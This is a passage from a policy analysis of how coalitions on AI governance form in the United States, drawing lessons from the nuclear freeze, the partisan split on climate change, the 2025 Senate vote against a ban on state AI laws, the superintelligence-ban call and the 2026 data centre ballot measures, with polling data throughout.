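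That timing does not prove they caused it. Gauchat thought conservatives were probably reacting to the growing role of science in regulation, which could have happened without a campaign. Another sociologist, John Lee, gives more weight to messages from political elites. The same network also disputed acid rain and ozone loss, but failed to stop the United States from regulating the pollutants that caused them.

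Advocates' arguments can outlast the people who first made them. In 2024, The American Mind's *Manufacturing Consensus on Climate Change* still listed Nierenberg and Seitz as eminent scientists who had opposed climate alarm, although both had died more than fifteen years earlier.

Among advocates, the link between doubt about AI risk and doubt about climate risk is newer and less complete. Andreessen's manifesto and a few free-market groups treat AI and climate as one fight against regulation, while Beck and Bannon give conservative audiences the opposite message about AI. The largest campaign against strict AI rules has a reason to keep the issue out of party politics, because it wants allies in both parties. If party leaders adopted the manifesto's view that AI safety and environmentalism are the same movement, they would give their supporters the kind of cue that polls suggest many Republicans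 have not yet followed.

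## What clustering implies for coalitions on AI governance

Most people who dismiss one catastrophe take another seriously, so campaigners for AI rules do not face a single bloc of opponents. They can look for allies among people who reject climate policy or who refused a COVID-19 vaccine. In the United States, two earlier alliances of this kind, on nuclear weapons and climate change, began with support from both parties but ended up with mostly Democratic support.

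### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop alone. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* quotes Forsberg telling them that the "great majority" of Americans would agree if the demand applied to both countries. The organisers put their headquarters in St Louis, away from the established peace groups of the East Coast, and planned to win over major interest groups before turning to elections.

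Voters approved the nuclear freeze in places that also voted for candidates who opposed it. In November 1980 it won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it. Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Ronald Reagan carried on the same day. In the autumn of 1982 ten states voted on it and nine approved. California approved it by 52% to 48%, while electing a Republican senator who opposed the freeze and rejecting a measure on handgun control. Across five polls in 1983, support averaged 72% and opposition 20%.

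The organisations that joined were just as varied, including 25 national unions, the Roman Catholic Church and most large Protestant denominations. Jerry Falwell, the conservative preacher who led the Moral Majority, campaigned against the freeze, yet a Gallup poll found evangelical Christians in favour by more than three to one. Southern Changes' *The Freeze Down South* reports that West Virginia's senate endorsed the freeze by 28 votes to 5, though the state sent more of its young people to the military, per head, than any other.

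Congress gave the nuclear freeze movement less than the House vote suggests. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* describes it as non-binding, and Reagan's supporters had amended it so that any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. A week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the resolution that November.

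Maar blames the decline partly on politicians who found the freeze easy to endorse and then voted for new weapons. The White House also set out to take over the movement's language. One aide advised adopting the word "freeze" to win the "propaganda battle", and an anonymous letter circulated in the administration recommended stressing abortion, an issue that divided the Catholic bishops' supporters. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which offered frightened voters a different remedy. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September, and press coverage of the freeze fell after that year.

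The 1984 Democratic platform included the freeze, and Reagan won with 59% of the vote. If 72% of voters still favoured the freeze, at least 31% must have both favoured it and voted for Reagan (72 + 59 − 100). The figure is rough because the polls were a year old and did not cover exactly the same people, but millions of freeze supporters evidently cared more about something else.

Wittner argues that the campaign succeeded later. Reagan began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev credited the disarmament movement with shaping his thinking. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing and deploying new weapons and had cut their arsenals. Other historians give more credit to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. The public coalition lasted about four years, and the agreements came after it had lost its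 influence on elections.

### How climate change became a party issue

American politicians agreed about climate change mainly when agreeing committed them to little. George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 he signed a United Nations climate treaty that set no binding limits on emissions, which the Senate approved the same year. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any treaty that would bind the United States but not developing countries, or that would seriously harm the economy. Senators who wanted a stronger treaty could vote for the resolution, and so could senators who wanted no treaty at all.

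Voters had not yet split. In the late 1990s just under half of the supporters of each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views of Global Warming*, followed the same question over the next decade:

| Say the effects of global warming have begun | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
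|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |

The best evidence that leaders moved first comes from the autumn of 1997, when the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol. *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) reports surveys of Americans taken before and after the campaign. Average opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it.

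On climate change, Republicans may have been reacting to Democrats more than following their own leaders. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, analysed decades of news coverage and found that Republican scepticism tended to rise after statements by Democratic politicians. Some prominent Republicans lagged behind their voters. John McCain supported limits on emissions as the party's presidential candidate in 2008, when the partisan gap among voters was already more than 30 points. A year later, only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to impose such limits.

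These studies rely mostly on timing, so a third cause, such as growing awareness of what climate policy would cost, could have shifted politicians' views first and voters' views later. But if Republicans reacted against Democratic leaders, a campaign can lose one party's voters simply because the other party's politicians adopt it.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

The AI scientists and company heads who signed the 2023 statement on AI risk agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement didn't propose any laws. That made it easy to sign, and a majority of Americans agreed with it when Rethink Priorities surveyed them. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war made the claim more forceful.

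The statement attracted heavy press coverage but little lasting public interest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tracked online searches and found that few people looked up "AI extinction" after the statement appeared. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

The signatories disagreed when legislators proposed rules. Sam Altman, one of them, said at a Senate hearing in May 2025 that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", and some technology leaders welcomed a plan to stop states from writing such rules.

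### The Senate vote of July 2025

Republican leaders had put that plan into a budget bill. It would have kept states from regulating AI for ten years, and a later version withheld federal money for broadband from states that did. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The opponents had different reasons, according to Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*:

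- Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended the right of states to make their own laws.
- Parents whose children had died after online harms wanted companies held to account. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.
- Country musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against copying an artist's voice without consent.
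- AI safety advocates thought the plan would let companies escape responsibility for their products.

*Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents, along with think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. They only needed to agree on stopping one measure, so a conservative who wanted states' rights and a progressive who wanted strict AI rules could both oppose it.

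Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the main Republican critics, had accepted a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including ones on child safety and artists' voices. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that the deal collapsed during the overnight voting. Cruz said it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not withdrawn, and then voted with the majority.

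No federal law had overridden state AI laws by the end of November 2026, but the attempts continued. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, describes a second attempt in Congress in November 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, according to EPIC, the new version dropped many testing requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), by contrast, describes Connecticut as a defeat for the industry.

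Some of the pressure now comes from both parties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new requirements for AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November Trahan, whose party takes control of the House in January, called for a version that would let states keep any rules stricter than the federal ones.

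### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 a group of public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the ban would end only when scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it.

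The signatories included Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, the former Democratic official Susan Rice and the Pope's adviser on AI. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) also lists evangelical leaders, economists and artists. Each could sign for a different reason, because the text's list of concerns, quoted in Gizmodo, ranges from "human economic obsolescence" and lost civil liberties to national security and extinction.

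Part of this alliance was still working together eleven months later. On 15 September 2026, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke in Washington at a conference called the Pro-Human Assembly. 凤凰网's *美国左右翼罕见同台* (2026), a Chinese report based partly on Reuters, also lists Blackburn, the president of the AFL-CIO union federation and the head of the National Association of Evangelicals. Both sides in the fight over the nuclear freeze courted union leaders and evangelicals. Reagan gave his "evil empire" speech to the same association in 1983 to turn its members against the freeze.

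Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, describes AI as an issue that scrambles traditional alliances. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) notes that the president wanted to speed AI up. Legislation tests such alliances more than a conference does. Earlier in the month of the summit, Sanders and Greg Casar, who leads the progressives in the House, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause more advanced AI until a new federal regulator was in place. To support the bill, conservatives who signed the 2025 call would have to accept a large new federal agency.

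### The data centre votes

On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided local ballot measures on data centres. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures and found that the side favouring restrictions won 46. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a CNBC count of 41, but both sources found that voters nearly always favoured restrictions. The typical restriction won about 77% of the vote.

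Supporters came from both parties. CBS News exit polls found that 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey in which the figures were 76% and 52%. The gap between the parties was wide, at about 25 points in both surveys, but a majority of each party was opposed.

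Their reasons were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) stresses electricity costs and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces part of the opposition to Black environmental groups that had fought pollution for years. In an OpenAI-funded national survey of 1,952 voters, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres and 15% named harm from AI.

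A month is too short to judge whether this coalition will hold, and it may already be turning partisan. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after advertisements that called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". The survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo argue that the issue helped Democrats win Congress and gives them a reason to pursue AI regulation. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, Democrats taking up the issue would probably make Republican voters doubt the case for regulation.

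### Bundling AI with other catastrophes

One strategy is to present AI as one of several threats to civilisation, as the 2023 statement did. It should appeal most to people who already worry about everything. YouGov's 2023 poll gives a sense of how many people it could alienate. In that poll 52% were concerned about climate change ending humanity and 46% about AI. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.3, the public would divide like this:

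| | Concerned about climate change | Not concerned about climate change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI | 31% | 15% | 46% |
| Not concerned about AI | 21% | 33% | 54% |
| Total | 52% | 48% | 100% |

On these assumptions, a third of the people worried about AI are not worried about climate change, and a campaign that treats the two as one cause may put them off. It might also persuade some of the 21% who worry only about climate change, but the evidence for this is weak, since people who rejected the 2023 statement often did so because they cared more about another danger.

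The drawback of pairing AI with another danger depends on which danger is chosen. The parties are much further apart on climate change, which the 2023 statement left out, than on infectious disease or nuclear war. A warning can also connect AI to another danger directly, for example by saying that terrorists could use AI to design a biological weapon. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes a message test in which messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Such warnings may reach the conservatives whom a comparison with climate change would put off.

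### Keeping AI separate

Campaigners who keep AI separate from other causes can work with people who reject climate policy. Among Republicans, 54% told AP-NORC in September 2026 that AI was developing too fast, and only 24% told Pew in 2025 that climate change was a major threat. If both figures held at the same time, at least 30% of Republicans would think AI is developing too fast but not see climate change as a major threat (54 + 76 − 100). Beck and Bannon are prominent examples.

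But campaigners cannot fully control what voters connect with AI. In the August survey on data centres, 28% of respondents gave environmental damage as a reason for their opposition. Opponents of regulation can make the connection too, as Marc Andreessen does in his manifesto. Environmental harm divides the parties most in the poll Labow reported, so a group that wants Republican allies would do better to talk about control and jobs than about water and emissions, even though water and emissions draw many Democrats to the issue.

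Separate campaigns also have trouble agreeing on what to ask for. The Senate coalition of 2025 opposed a ban on state laws, and the signatories of the superintelligence call wanted a ban on a technology that does not yet exist. Neither had to settle who would regulate AI companies or how much that should cost. The nuclear freeze campaign could also avoid such details until the House wrote a resolution.

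### Building on concrete harms

A third strategy starts with the harms people already notice. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested it on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages about AI on six themes. Respondents answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each person saw every message about three times, which let the researchers rank the messages.

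Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, followed by inequality, mental health and, in last place, extinction. In the paper's results, extinction was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract says it did worst in every group. Messages about children were the most consistent, doing well however the researchers worded them. Although jobs ranked first, people in focus groups worried about losing work but rarely saw it as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

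The method measures only which messages people prefer over others. A message can come last and still persuade, and nobody in the test was asked to sign a petition or call a representative. The researchers work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, so they have an interest in how to mobilise people, but no obvious interest in which theme wins.

The nuclear freeze movement is the hardest case for their conclusion to explain. They argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and cannot picture dangers without precedent, but fear of nuclear war brought nearly a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982. They respond that Americans then had seen pictures of Hiroshima and remembered the Second World War. AI has not destroyed a city, so extinction by AI may remain more abstract than nuclear war was.

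A stronger objection is that support won on concrete harms may not extend to rules for frontier models, the most advanced systems, whose dangers most voters will never see. The data centre votes offer some support for it. Lundry found that restrictions did worse the less directly the ballot asked about data centres:

| What the measure asked | Measures | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
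| Whether people want data centres locally (advisory) | 10 | 81% |
| Whether to allow a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on any size | 4 | 78% |
| A temporary pause | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules of procedure that do not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

Frontier rules are procedural and require companies to publish safety plans, accept audits and report accidents. The comparison is imperfect because there were only five measures, one of which lost heavily, and they dealt with zoning and large developments. In polls that ask directly about stricter rules for AI, majorities in both parties support them.

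Legislators can also address the concrete complaints without addressing frontier risks. The failed 2025 compromise exempted laws on child safety and musicians' voices from its ban on state AI laws, which would have removed two of the strongest reasons to oppose it. The FRONTIER Act would preserve state protections for children and consumers while limiting state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incidents. Trahan's version would also protect stricter state laws in those areas, but a coalition of only parents and musicians would have little reason to insist on it.

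The strategy works better when the concrete harm and the frontier risk share a remedy. A law that makes developers liable for the damage their systems cause would help a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot and also give companies a reason to prevent a catastrophe. A law on chatbots for children would do much less to prevent a catastrophe.

### Messengers

If people dismiss a risk because they distrust those who warn about it, giving them more information will do little. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 American surveys taken between 2002 and 2010 and found that scientific information had a minimal effect on public concern. Statements by political leaders and the state of the economy mattered much more.

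Vaccine experiments have tested whether the messenger matters. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021) showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans either an endorsement of the COVID-19 vaccine by Republican leaders, an endorsement by Democratic leaders or a neutral video. Vaccination intentions among those who saw the Republican leaders were 7.0% higher than among those who saw the Democrats and 5.7% higher than in the neutral group.

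*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger trial that measured actual vaccinations. The researchers spent $100,000 on YouTube advertisements in which Donald Trump recommended the vaccine, and showed them in 1,014 randomly chosen counties. They estimated that the advertisements led to about 104,000 extra vaccinations, at roughly a dollar each. The estimate was not statistically significant by the usual standard, so chance could explain it.

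*Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021) describes a month-long campaign of online videos in two competitive congressional districts. The videos featured speakers conservatives might trust, such as a former Republican congressman and an evangelical climate scientist. Republicans there became several percentage points more likely than Republicans elsewhere to accept that climate change is happening and harmful. The effect was small compared with the gap between the parties, and it is unclear how long it lasted.

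Evidence of this kind is scarce for AI. In the message test, warnings about jobs and children did better when they described the risk than when they cited other people's agreement about it, which is a reason to doubt that lists of famous signatories move the public much. In the same paper's five-country survey, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Warnings from company heads may therefore do little to persuade people who distrust business.

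The coalitions of 2025 and 2026 already include messengers whom Republicans might believe, such as Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Marsha Blackburn and evangelical leaders, as well as bereaved parents, who as a group belong to no party. But these messengers speak mostly about children, states' rights or human dignity, and little research shows whether hearing them makes people take frontier risks more seriously.

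### Agreement without priority

Broad agreement has little political effect when few people vote on the issue. In the June 2026 poll reported by Jain, 27% of voters thought extinction by AI was likely, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two.

About 2% of voters therefore held both positions, compared with the 1.6% (0.27 × 0.06) expected by chance. The 2% is uncertain because of rounding, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority. Most of the 6% who prioritized AI must have had some other reason, perhaps their jobs or children.

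The November election produced similar results. In the survey paid for by OpenAI, 3% of voters named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, which put them 14th of 15 issues. Question wording changed the answers a great deal. When the pollsters asked one random half of respondents how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them, 57% said "a lot" or "some". When they first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, 33% said yes.

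*From Catastrophic to Concrete* notes that when an issue matters little to the public, officials and organised interests usually decide policy. That favours the well-funded campaign against strict state rules. The message test sought ways to raise AI's priority, but its most effective themes may raise the priority of the wrong rules.

Events can raise an issue's priority faster than messages can. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the June poll with Jain, feared that only a crisis would make voters care. Jain compared AI to abortion, noting that polls had understated how strongly voters would react once the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it. In the June poll, voters opposed bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most used.
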